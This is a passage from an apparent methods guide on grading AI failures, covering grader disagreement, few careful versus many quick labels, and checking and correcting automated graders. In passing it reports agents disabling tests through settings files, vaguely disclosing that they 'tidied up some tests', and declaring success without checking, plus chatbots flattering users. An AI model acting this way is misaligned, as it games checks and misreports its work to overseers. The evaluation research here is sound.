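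The usual objection to keeping every label is that a decision still needs a rule. A chatbot either sends an answer or withholds it, and a developer either releases a model or waits, so the team must still decide how many objections are too many. Averaging the labels doesn't avoid that decision, because it gives every grader's view the same weight, whether or not the panel resembles the users. Keeping every label also keeps the graders' mistakes, which is why Kraus and Kroll reject the view that all answers to a subjective question are equally valid.

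Kraus and Kroll propose using the type of task to decide whether to remove or keep disagreement between graders. If a task has one observable answer, such as how often a name appears in a document, disagreement is error and the team should remove it. The team should keep disagreement on tasks that depend on the grader's own background and beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. They would also keep it on tasks in between, which guidelines can define well but which still leave room for reasonable doubt, such as saying what an ambiguous image shows.

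For AI failures, this last recommendation goes too far. Test tampering belongs in the middle group, but the graders disagreed about the skipped folder because the guidelines had a gap, not because they had different beliefs or backgrounds. If the team had only kept both labels, the next two graders would have run into the same gap. In such cases it is better to make a ruling and keep the original labels in the log.

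The team should adjudicate when a criterion is about what a system did, because its members need to be able to say which outputs failed. There is nothing to adjudicate when the criterion is about how people react, and the result is the share of people who said yes. If ten people judge each output, they can cover only 40 outputs with the 400 labels that two graders would need for 200.

Many yes-or-no decisions depend on people's reactions. For these, the team can keep the spread of reactions and set a threshold before anyone sees the results. For example, an answer could fail if at least three of ten users find it insulting. Under that rule, the answers that offended the three minority graders would all fail. The threshold is a judgement about how much offence is acceptable, so a named person should choose it and explain why, as with other conflicts of priority.

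Graders can differ in judgement even when a criterion is about what a system did. One agent told its user that it had "tidied up some tests", and the graders disagreed about whether this was fair warning. If both keep their answers after a second reading, the person responsible for the rubric has to rule, perhaps that a warning must name the tests. The team should then log the dispute as a difference of judgement, not a grader's mistake. If the team reports 19 failures and three of them count only because of this ruling, a reader who thinks a vague warning is good enough can subtract those three and use 16.

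## When a few careful labels tell more than many noisy ones

Adjudication and a full log take time that a team could spend labelling more outputs. In 100 hours, the team could collect 10,000 quick labels at 36 seconds each, or 300 careful ones at 20 minutes each. The careful labels will usually give a better estimate of how often a system fails if failures are rare, but the quick ones will usually be better for telling which of two systems fails more often.

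### Why more labels can leave the error unchanged

Random error comes from chance, such as which outputs ended up in the sample. It shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve it. Systematic error pushes every estimate in the same direction, and more labels don't reduce it.

A misreading that all the graders share clearly causes systematic error. Careless slips seem different, because some are misses and others are false alarms, and one might expect them to cancel out. In a failure rate they usually don't. When failures are rare, graders have few chances to miss one and many chances to flag a sound output by mistake. The rate they will report on average is:

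expected observed rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Here *r* is the base rate. The formula adds the failures graders catch to the sound outputs they wrongly flag. Suppose 5% of outputs fail, and quick grading has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Out of 1,000 outputs, graders will flag 40 of the 50 failures and about 47.5 of the 950 sound outputs. The observed rate is 8.75%, and more than half of the flags are false alarms.

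With 10,000 labels, the 95% confidence interval around this figure is narrow, from about 8.2% to 9.3%, but it doesn't contain the true rate. With 300 error-free labels, the team would typically find 15 failures and get a wider interval, from about 3% to 8%, that does contain it.

The root mean square error combines both kinds of error into one typical distance from the truth:

typical error = √(systematic error² + standard error²)

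For the 10,000 noisy labels, the systematic error is 3.75 percentage points and the standard error only 0.28, so the typical error is 3.8 points. For the 300 error-free labels, the systematic error is zero and the standard error is 1.3 points, which is also the typical error. About 34 error-free labels would do as well as the 10,000 noisy ones, and raising the 10,000 to a million would barely change that. (This says more about the noisy labels than about the 34, which have a 17% chance of containing no failure at all.)

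Every team makes some labelling errors, but careful labels can still be useful. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, the estimate from the 300 labels would average 5.7%, with a typical error of 1.5 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| True failure rate | Expected rate from noisy labels | Typical error, 10,000 noisy labels | Typical error, 300 error-free labels |
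|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 4.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 8.75% | 3.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 20% | 20% | 0.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 42.5% | 7.5 points | 2.9 points |

At a base rate of 20%, misses and false alarms each affect 4% of all outputs and cancel out, so the many noisy labels give a much more accurate estimate than the few careful ones. But a team can't know that it is near this point unless it already knows the base rate, sensitivity and specificity. A team that knew the sensitivity and specificity could correct the noisy rate at any base rate, but measuring them takes careful labels too.

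Having several quick graders vote on each output can also remove much of the systematic error, provided that they make different mistakes. Suppose three graders each label the same 3,333 outputs, again about 10,000 labels in total, and their errors are independent. The majority verdicts centre on 5.2%, with a typical error of 0.4 points. Matching that would take about 2,700 error-free labels. If all three graders make the same mistakes on the same outputs, the majority rate is 8.75% again, and real graders fall somewhere between these two cases.

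### Telling two models apart

Suppose one model fails 5% of the time and another 8%, and the team spends 100 hours on each:

| | 10,000 noisy labels per model | 300 error-free labels per model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failure rates | 8.75% and 11% | 5% and 8% |
| Expected gap | 2.25 points | 3 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.42 points | 2.0 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 5.3 | 1.5 |

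Both noisy rates are wrong, but false alarms raise them by nearly the same amount, so most of the systematic error disappears when the team subtracts one from the other. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here. Even so, the 10,000 noisy labels would almost always show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, while the 300 careful labels would do so only about a third of the time.

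In this comparison, one error-free label is worth about 2.6 noisy ones but takes 33 times as long as a single noisy one. Careful grading is therefore a poor use of the team's hours unless the quick labels are much noisier than they are here or the careful ones are much quicker to produce.

All of this holds only if graders make errors at the same rates on both models. Suppose the worse model writes more polished answers. Graders miss more of its failures, so their sensitivity on its outputs is only 0.60. They also find less to object to in its sound answers, so their specificity is 0.97. The observed failure rate is then:

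(0.08 × 0.60) + (0.92 × 0.03) = 7.6%

The model that fails 8% of the time now appears better than the one that fails 5% of the time, whose measured failure rate is still 8.75%. With 10,000 labels for each model, the gap is about three standard errors in the wrong direction, and more labels would only make the team more confident in the wrong ranking. With 300 error-free labels per model, the team would rank the two correctly about 93% of the time.

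A small difference in specificity can reverse the order of the two models. If sensitivity is the same for both, raising specificity on the worse model's outputs from 95% to 97.5% is enough. Sensitivity on those outputs would have to fall from 80% to below 52% to reverse the order on its own. When failures are rare, a team that suspects its graders of favouring one model should therefore check for false alarms before misses.

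### One grader per output or three

The team also has to decide whether to spread the quick labels over 10,000 outputs, with one label each, or over 3,333 outputs, with three labels each and the majority verdict taken. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that labelling more items once each is usually preferable when the aim is to find the better of two binary classifiers, which are programs that answer yes or no, such as spam filters. Researchers have long preferred several labels per item, at least for test data.

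The intuition takes only a few lines. Suppose each label is right with probability *q*, and one classifier is more accurate than the other by ε. Mistaken labels shrink the expected gap in measured accuracy to:

(2q − 1) × ε

If *q* is 0.8, a true gap of 5 percentage points shrinks to 3. A majority of three such graders is right 89.6% of the time, which widens the measured gap by a factor of 1.32, to about 4 points. Using the same number of labels to grade three times as many items once each would instead cut the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. Voting among three graders can never widen the gap by a factor of more than 1.5, so grading more items is always the better use of the labels. For example, suppose two classifiers are 80% and 85% accurate, all errors are independent, and 1,500 labels are available. Labelling 1,500 items once would identify the better classifier about 98% of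 the time, compared with about 95% for labelling 500 items three times.

The full proof is harder and covers only sufficiently large budgets. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for any budget, and single labels were consistently best in a computer search through nearly five billion combinations of settings.

The theorem assumes that graders are right more often than not and that their errors do not favour the worse classifier. Only items on which the classifiers disagree affect the ranking. Suppose the better one alone is right on 12% of items and the worse one alone on 8%, a true gap of 4 points. If graders are right on 65% of the 12% and on 75% of the 8%, the expected gap with single labels is −0.4 points, and labelling more items only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Errors could favour the worse classifier in this way if its developers had trained it on part of the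 test set, so that it had learned the labels' mistakes. With seven graders per item, the expected gap becomes +0.3 points.

A further assumption is that, when items vary in difficulty, voting does not improve the labels much more on items that only the better classifier gets right. If it did, voting would help that classifier in a way that single labels can't.

Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for teams that need a precise error rate and for cases where the items are expensive. The second exception matters for AI agents. If producing a run costs as much as having one grader read it, a run with three labels costs only twice as much as a run with one. The same budget then covers only twice as many runs with single grading, instead of three times as many, and random error falls by a factor of only 1.41. By the same rough argument as before, three graders per run are better if each is right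 less than about 71% of the time.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to labelling failures either. Two spam filters judge the same email, so one label scores both, and a mistaken label doesn't affect their ranking if they agree. But chatbots write different answers, so each answer needs its own label, and labelling mistakes on one don't cancel those on the other. The table below compares three ways of allocating 10,000 labels per model with the quick graders from the earlier example. Each figure is the expected gap in standard errors, so higher is better.

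| True failure rates | One grader per output | Three graders per output | Two graders, and a third if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 8% | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 1% and 2% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

At the lower rates, false alarms outnumber the true failures, and voting removes most of them. Using a third grader only for disputes takes about 2.1 labels per output instead of three, which makes voting competitive even at the higher rates. Dorner and Hardt mention that this scheme might change their conclusion, but they don't analyse it. The figures are again based on the assumption that graders' errors are independent and equally common on both models.

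### A test with professional translators

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested the choice on real ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked errors in 15 sets of English-to-German translations and 13 sets of English-to-Chinese translations, nearly all produced by machines. Three translators rated every version of each of the 181 documents, producing nearly 140,000 ratings.

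Riley and colleagues then drew many smaller simulated studies from these ratings. For each pair of studies, they checked whether the second put the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. The stable ranking probability is the share of pairs that passed. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation and half as many documents.

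The individual ratings were noisy. When two translators ranked the systems on a single document, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese, where 1 means the same order. Over all the documents that both had rated, it rose to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese. Much of their disagreement was therefore random error that averages out over more documents, which is why spreading the ratings widely worked.

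The researchers also roughly doubled the stability of the German rankings by having one translator grade every system's version of a document, instead of handing out translations without restriction. A harsh translator then marks down all the systems alike. A team comparing two chatbots can do the same by giving each grader both answers to a prompt, though this won't help if graders are harsher on one chatbot's style.

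The raters were experts who did this work regularly, so less experienced graders may benefit more from a second opinion. The study also measured the reliability of the rankings, not their validity. Riley and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### When the spread of opinion matters

A team can't rely on majority verdicts to learn how divided people are, and it can learn little from the separate labels of three graders. If 40% of users find an answer insulting, there is a 22% chance that none of three graders objects to it. With ten graders, the chance is 0.6%.

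In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied both this aim and the usual one. They conclude that adding graders per item is often more effective than adding items, which looks like the opposite of what Dorner and Hardt found.

They built a simulator from real human labels of toxic comments, chatbot conversations, offensive content and tweets about jobs. In the simulator, model A answers exactly as people do, and model B's answers mix in random noise, here at a level of 30%. Both models give as many responses per item as there are graders. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of labels that could show at the 5% significance level that A is better. They scored the models in several ways, including these two:

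| Data | Answer options | Matching the most common answer | Matching the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 2,500 labels, 1 grader per item | 1,000 labels, 120 graders per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 3 | 1,000 labels, 1 grader per item | 500 labels, 80 graders per item |
| Offensive content | 2 | 2,500 labels, 2 graders per item | 1,000 labels, 140 graders per item |
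| Job tweets, point of view | 5 | 250 labels, 1 grader per item | 250 labels, 40 graders per item |
| Job tweets, job changes | 12 | 500 labels, 100 graders per item | 250 labels, 240 graders per item |

For ordinary accuracy, which measures how often a model matches the most common answer, one or two graders per item were enough on four of the five datasets, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt. This is because voting hides the difference between the models. Model B's noise rarely changes its most common answer, so with enough responses per item its verdicts match model A's. More responses per item also leave fewer items to compare the models on. In one example with 2,500 responses, model A had the higher accuracy in 86% of simulations with one response per item, 65% with ten and 48% with 50.

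The second set of job tweets is an exception, probably because a single response doesn't reliably show which of 12 answers is most common. In further simulations with one answer more common than the rest, accuracy was highest with one grader for two options, ten for five options and 80 for 12. That is another reason to use yes-or-no criteria when labels are scarce. Dorner and Hardt's theorem covers only yes-or-no labels, and they too suspect that more options could make voting worthwhile.

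To match the spread of answers, a model must get the proportions right on every item, and one or two labels per item are too few to show those proportions. Adding graders reduces this noise until the difference between the models becomes clear. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, by Homan, Korn and colleagues, reports much the same for models that predict numerical ratings.

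But some of these designs would be very risky in practice. A team with 1,000 labels and 120 graders per item would judge only eight comments, and a team with 250 labels and 240 graders per item would judge only one tweet. Such small samples work in the simulator because model B is noisy in the same way on every item. A real chatbot might insult people only when they mention religion, and eight prompts could easily miss that. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and didn't test their designs on newly collected labels.

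The best number of graders also depended on the statistic. For the spread of answers, the designs with the narrowest confidence intervals used one to eight graders per item. The designs in the table still gave the strongest evidence of a difference, because adding graders widened the intervals but increased the measured gap by even more.

Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a later summary for a general audience, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten are often needed. For majority-vote accuracy, they advise adding items rather than raters, so the warning applies mainly to studies of the range of opinion. They also note that about 1,000 labels can be enough if the design suits the measure.

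A single grader per answer is enough to estimate how often users object on average, if the graders are a random sample of users. A result of 20% could mean that everyone objects to the same fifth of the answers, or that each answer draws objections from a fifth of users. Adding a second grader to each answer would distinguish these cases, because both graders would object to 20% of the answers in the first case and only 4% in the second. A team needs ten or more graders per answer to learn which answers divide people and how deeply.

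### Graders bring their habits with them

The calculations so far treat every label as if it came from a different person. In practice, one grader labels hundreds of outputs and is strict or lenient on all of them. Suppose graders flag 10% of outputs on average, but their personal rates vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If 1,000 outputs are each labelled once, all by the same grader, the estimated rate will typically be off by 3.1 points. If ten graders label 100 outputs each, the error falls to 1.3 points, and with 50 graders labelling 20 each, it falls to 1.0.

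Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of such habits by resampling real labels. In one dataset, 123 people had each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers either used the same panel for every conversation or drew new people for each one. They again compared a model that answers as people do with one whose answers they had partly randomised.

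The models were harder to tell apart when one panel labelled every conversation. With 20% of the worse model's answers randomised, it took 25,000 labels to show a difference in accuracy when new people were drawn for each conversation, and even 50,000 were not enough with one panel. With 30% randomised, 1,000 labels were enough to show a difference in the spread of opinion either way, but the best number of people per conversation was 40 with new people and 100 with one panel.

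With a fixed panel, using one grader per output lets one person's opinions decide every label, so larger panels unsurprisingly do better. The toxic-comment data are closer to ordinary crowdwork, because different people labelled each batch of 20 comments. Taking the batches into account raised the number of labels needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500, but one grader per comment was still the best choice.

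The study recommends that dataset creators seriously consider more graders per item. The toxic-comment results suggest that for a team interested in majority verdicts, it may be cheaper to keep one grader per output and divide the outputs among more people. But the evidence is mixed. Even with new people for each item, the best number of graders for accuracy was 40 on the chatbot conversations and 100 on the offensive content, whereas in the earlier simulator it was one or two on the same datasets. It isn't clear why the results differ. The newer study used the actual labels instead of a fitted distribution, added noise differently, and sometimes drew the same person repeatedly because the real panels were too small.

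### A small adjudicated set in eye-disease grading

Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can cause blindness. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues at Google used more than 1.6 million photographs with unadjudicated grades to train a program to grade its severity. To choose settings such as image resolution, they used only 3,737 photographs. Three retina specialists had graded these independently and then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

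In a separate test set of 1,958 photographs, individual specialists caught only 74% to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease in the final consensus, with a specificity of about 99%. A majority vote of the three caught 88.1%. If their errors were independent, a vote would catch between 87% and 89%, so voting seems to have worked about as well as it could. The specialists identified the remaining 11.9% only through discussion. They discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on, so these figures leave out any case that all three missed.

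Three general ophthalmologists also graded the test set. According to the abstract of the journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), their majority vote had a sensitivity of 83.8%, only slightly above that of the best single specialist. Their most common error relative to the consensus was missing microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), which accounted for 36% of the 193 discrepancies.

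Careful labels also changed the result of a comparison between versions of the program. The researchers scored each version by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the program ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. For mild or worse disease, higher image resolution improved the AUC by only about 1% when the researchers used the specialists' majority vote as the reference. When they used the adjudicated consensus instead, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984.

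A likely explanation is that low resolution and hurried grading cause the same misses. A microaneurysm may take up a pixel or less in the smaller images and about seven pixels in the larger ones. If graders also tend to miss it, their labels will match the low-resolution program's output, and the better program's detection will be scored as a false alarm. This would violate Dorner and Hardt's assumption that label errors don't favour the worse classifier. It is most likely to happen when a system has become better than its graders at detecting something.

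Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with part of the program's overall improvement. The AUC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.934 to 0.986, but the adjudicated set's contribution is hard to isolate because the researchers also enlarged the training set, raised the resolution and changed the program's architecture.

The best balance between the number of labels and their quality may differ between training a model and testing one. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became more important than adding new ones as the noise increased. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found that the best mix of cheap and expensive labels changed with the budget. Both results are about training, so neither shows how to label a test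 set.

### Choosing a design for the aim

Most of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from their different aims. Dorner and Hardt, like Riley and colleagues, wanted to rank systems correctly, and both teams found that a fixed budget is better spent on more items than on more graders per item. The case for ten or more graders rests mainly on measures of how widely opinions vary. Krause and colleagues needed the right answer for each photograph, because they were choosing between versions of a program that differed on details graders often miss. The disagreement about accuracy on the chatbot conversations and the offensive content remains, since both studies of those data had the same aim.

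A team with several aims can split its time, for example by labelling thousands of outputs quickly and a random few hundred of them carefully.

| Aim | Suitable design | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often a system fails, when failures are rare | A few hundred careful labels on random outputs | The sample contains too few failures for a precise rate |
| Find which of two systems fails more, at rates of about 5% or above | One grader per output and as many outputs as possible, with each grader labelling both systems | Graders make more errors on one system than on the other |
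| Find which of two systems fails more, at rates of about 1% | Two graders per output and a third for disputes | Graders raise the same false alarms |
| Compare agents whose runs are expensive to produce | Several graders per run, especially if single labels are often wrong | The runs cover too few kinds of task |
| Estimate how often users object on average | One grader per output and many different graders | A few people provide most of the labels |
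| Find which outputs divide users, and how deeply | Ten or more graders per output, chosen to represent the users | The outputs are too few to represent ordinary use |
| Choose between versions of a system that may notice more than its graders | Adjudicated labels, including some on outputs where the graders agreed | All the graders miss the same failures |

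## Using human labels to check and correct an automated grader

Reading 6,000 agent runs at 20 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, so researchers often label a small sample by hand and have a language model grade the rest. They can then use the human labels to estimate how often the model is wrong and to correct the failure rate calculated from its grades.

### From 182 labelled runs to 5,898

Shi and colleagues worked this way when they studied why leading models fail at hard agent tasks. Their appendix describes the labelling in more detail than the main text but gives different numbers, with 182 runs instead of 200 and six graders instead of two.

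To find failure modes, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 read a sample of failed runs and write one sentence on the cause of each failure. They then turned these sentences into criteria. The appendix lists 16 criteria at this point and 18 from then on.

Two panels of three people independently labelled 182 other failed runs, which covered a range of benchmarks, models and agent software. They answered yes or no on every criterion and cited evidence from the trajectory. Kappa between the two panels, pooled over all 18 criteria, was 0.66. Shi and colleagues dropped the six criteria with a kappa below 0.5.

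For each of the 12 remaining criteria, the gold label was yes if anyone in either panel had said yes. The automated grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the task, the test code, a reference solution, the full trajectory and all 12 definitions. It had to choose up to three criteria per run and give a citation for each. Shi and colleagues then revised the definitions over 14 rounds to bring its verdicts closer to the gold labels.

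Some of the findings are useful to anyone who writes instructions for an automated grader. Changing one definition at a time worked better than changing several, because a stricter definition of one failure moved borderline runs into a neighbouring category. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each criterion took 12 times as many calls and gave worse results than presenting the criteria in a single list. For runs that hit their time limit, kappa was 0.48 with the original short definition but fell to zero with an elaborate instruction to give that criterion priority.

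The final version of the automated grader reached a pooled kappa of 0.51 against the gold labels. Six of the 12 criteria reached 0.5 individually. Shi and colleagues report those six separately and combine the others. They then ran the grader on all 5,898 failed runs on hard tasks. (The main text gives 6,028, and the rows of the results table add up to 5,889.) The grader returned usable answers for 98.4% of them. Most of the rest had transcripts too long for the model, so the missing runs are not a random sample.

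### Is this automated grader as good as it looks?

Shi and colleagues appear to have tuned and scored the automated grader on the same 182 runs, which makes the kappa of 0.51 too optimistic. Suppose 14 versions of the instructions were equally good, and each measured kappa had a standard error of 0.04. If the errors were independent, the highest measured kappa would typically be about 0.07 above the true value. The effect on the pooled kappa is probably smaller, since all the versions were scored on the same runs and their errors tended to go in the same direction. It could be larger for a criterion with only a handful of true cases. Picking out the six criteria that scored at least 0.5 on those runs biases their scores further upward. Tuning on 120 of the runs and scoring once on the other 62 would have avoided both problems.

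The gold labels are also biased towards failure, because an output counts as a failure if either human grader flags it. In the earlier example with 20 failures among 200 outputs, this "either" rule counted about 30. A flawless automated grader would flag only the 20 real failures, so its kappa against the gold labels would be 0.74. Tuning could raise that score only by making the grader repeat the human graders' false alarms.

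Shi and colleagues don't say whether every panel member read every run or the panel divided the runs. If all six read everything and each had a specificity of 0.97, the rule would flag about 17% of sound outputs on any one criterion. The requirement to cite evidence probably kept false alarms well below that, and the rule catches failures that most readers would miss in a long trajectory. But the rule fits badly with a limit of three criteria per run. On "unverified claim", which covers agents that declare success without checking their work, the automated grader flagged far fewer runs than were flagged in the gold labels.

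Dropping criteria with low agreement may hide real failures. The first panel never used three of the six dropped criteria, so their kappa could not exceed zero. One of the three, "premature termination", covers runs that end just after the agent announces its next step. Its definition is almost the same as that of "plan over implementation", which was kept. The panels may have given the same runs different labels, in which case merging the two criteria would have been better than dropping one.

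Another dropped criterion covers tests that demand something the task never stated. People found it hard to apply consistently, but Shi and colleagues rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken, so this may be one of the more important failures to count. Six of the 12 remaining criteria are combined into an "others" group, which appears in 17% to 24% of runs, about as often as algorithmic bugs.

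On the six criteria reported separately, the automated grader's mean kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.71 between the human panels. Shi and colleagues describe this as "essentially matching", which is generous, since the automated grader's shortfall from perfect agreement (0.39) is about a third larger than the panels' (0.29). With 182 runs, the gap could be partly chance, but it could also be wider than it looks, because the tuning and the choice of criteria raised the automated grader's score.

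### Equal agreement, different errors

Even if the two kappas had been identical, the automated grader might not have been as good as a person. Suppose two people each mislabel a random 10% of outputs on a yes-or-no criterion. They will both be right on 81% of outputs and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Now suppose an automated grader also mislabels 10% of outputs, but all of its errors are on runs in which the agent disabled a test through a settings file. It will also agree with each person on 82% of outputs.

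A majority of three such people would be right 97% of the time, but running the automated grader three times would repeat the same mistakes. If one model disables tests through settings more often than another, the automated grader will favour that model, whereas the random human errors would affect both models about equally.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) report enough detail in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* to show something like this in real labels. They studied how 14 models reply when a user challenges an answer. To label the replies, Llama 3.3 70B answered four questions about each of the 32,340, including how the replying model treated its original claim and whether it deferred to someone else's authority. One expert labelled 320 of the replies, and a second expert labelled 100 of those.

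| | Automated grader and first expert | The two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Replies compared | 320 | 100 |
| Kappa, all four questions | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Kappa, what happened to the claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |

These figures make the automated grader look at least as good as a second expert, but it often disagreed with answers that both experts gave. On the question about the claim, graders had to decide whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced it. The two experts agreed on 69 of the 100 replies, and the automated grader matched them on only 44.9% of those, contradicting them on about 38. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that the similar kappas reflect a difficult distinction rather than a fault in the automated grader, but two experts probably wouldn't make the same mistake on more than half of the replies they agree about.

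(The 44.9% is hard to reconcile with the automated grader's 70.9% agreement with the first expert over all 320 replies. Both can be true only if that agreement was at most 62% on the 100 shared replies and at least 75% on the other 220. The shared replies may have been harder.)

Grouping "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced" removes most of the problem. The automated grader then matches the experts' shared verdict 85.2% of the time. It counted the models as maintaining their claim in 65% of replies and modifying it in another 18.4%. The combined figure of about 83% is therefore more trustworthy than either figure alone.

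An automated grader can agree with people more than they agree with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results for 3,611 health questions. On 3,000 answers that physicians had already graded, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.707, compared with 0.681 among the physicians. One would expect this from an excellent grader, because its agreement with a physician is reduced by only one physician's mistakes, whereas agreement between two physicians is reduced by mistakes from both. But a grader with a modest blind spot could produce the same numbers.

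### Comparing automated graders with one another

Researchers also check an automated grader by replacing it with another model. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots flatter users, claim to have feelings, fail to disclose that they are AI or otherwise encourage unhealthy attachment. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 26 models on 3,147 checks, each testing whether a reply to a particular message breaks a particular rule. Huang and colleagues compared Claude's verdicts with human judgements and repeated the grading with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the models hardly changed with the grader, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96.

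That is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on which company made the automated grader, but weaker evidence that the violation rates are accurate, because all three graders could make the same error. The automated graders in the Rwandan study agreed with one another and still missed bias that local clinicians noticed.

Claude Opus 4.6 also helped decide what the benchmark contains. A rule became a check for a message only if Claude Opus 4.6 found that at least one of three older models had broken it. If Claude Opus 4.6 cannot recognise some kind of flattery, the benchmark probably contains few checks for that kind. Replacing the grader at the last step won't reveal the gap. To find it, people would have to read some of the replies for which no check exists.

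It also matters whether the automated grader is equally accurate on every system it grades. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, tested agents in which a cheap model does the work and can consult a stronger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted more than 1,600 failed runs by their main MAST failure mode, and the researchers checked 40 of its labels by hand, ten from each of four set-ups. They agreed with all ten labels for two of the set-ups, eight for another and seven for the last.

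The stronger model in these experiments was also Gemini 3.1 Pro, so in the set-up where it worked alone, it graded its own failures. People agreed with 8 of its 10 labels there, but that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. Even if the automated grader were equally accurate on all four set-ups, at least one would score 7 or lower about 40% of the time. Distinguishing 95% accuracy on one system from 85% on another would take roughly 140 human labels for each.

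### Correcting the rate with sensitivity and specificity

If a team knows an automated grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the observed failure rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described the calculation in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The quick graders in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and reported a failure rate of 8.75%. The corrected rate is:

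(0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%

This is the true rate from that example. But a team never knows the specificity exactly. Suppose the team tested the automated grader on 200 sound outputs and it cleared 190 of them. The estimated specificity is 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.91 to 0.975. At 0.975 the corrected rate would be 8%, and at 0.91 it would be slightly below zero. Running the automated grader on a million more outputs would not narrow that range.

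An automated grader's false alarms distort estimates of rare failures the most. Shi and colleagues report syntax errors in 0.6% to 1.4% of runs, depending on the model and the agent software. A grader with a specificity of 0.99 would flag syntax errors in 1% of runs even if there were none. A few false alarms would matter much less for their larger figures, such as wrong factual answers in 23% to 27% of runs.

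The correction can also change how far apart two models are without changing their order. In EUDAIMONIA, Grok-4.7 broke 13.8% of the checks and Claude Opus 5.5 broke 28.6%. If the automated grader had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for both models (invented figures), the corrected rates would be 10.4% and 27.8%, and the ratio between them would rise from 2.1 to 2.7.

Agnoli and colleagues used the formula on real labels. They wanted to know how often the pages cited in Google's answers support the statements attached to them. HallOumi, a model that compares a statement with its source, found support for 47.1% of 12,175 statements. Two people then checked 100 statements between them. They judged 67 supported, of which HallOumi had accepted 51, and 33 unsupported, of which it had rejected 30. Treating support as the thing to detect gives a sensitivity of 0.761 and a specificity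 of 0.909, and a corrected rate of:

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670 = 56.7%

HallOumi was too strict in 16 of the 19 disagreements, so the correction goes in the right direction. The correction also widened the 95% interval from 46.1–48.2% to 45.3–68.6%. The original interval covered only chance variation among the 12,175 statements, while the corrected one also includes the uncertainty about HallOumi's errors, which were estimated from only 100 human labels.

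### Correcting the rate with the differences

Prediction-powered inference does not require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The team takes the automated failure rate on the outputs nobody labelled and adds the average difference between the human and automated verdicts on the outputs that people did label:

corrected rate = automated rate on the rest + (human rate − automated rate, both on the labelled outputs)

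Suppose a team has 6,200 agent runs. People label a random 200, and the automated grader labels everything. On the 200, the verdicts are:

| | Automated grader flags | Automated grader clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human flags** | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| **Human clears** | 12 | 170 | 182 |
| **Total** | 26 | 174 | 200 |

Kappa is 0.59. People flag 9% of these runs and the automated grader flags 13%. On the other 6,000 runs, the grader flags 840, or 14%. The corrected rate is 14% + (9% − 13%) = 10%.

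This figure has a margin of error of about 4.0 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 9% with the same margin, so the 6,000 automated labels have not made the team's estimate more precise. They reduce the random error that comes from which runs people happened to label, but the 16 disagreements introduce nearly as much random error as the 18 failures did. When failures are rare, this simple version helps only if disagreements are clearly fewer than failures.

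A tuned version gives the automated labels less weight when they are unreliable:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (automated rate on the rest − automated rate on the labelled outputs)

The best value of the weight λ depends on how closely the verdicts move together:

λ = covariance of the two verdicts / [(1 + n/N) × variance of the automated verdict]

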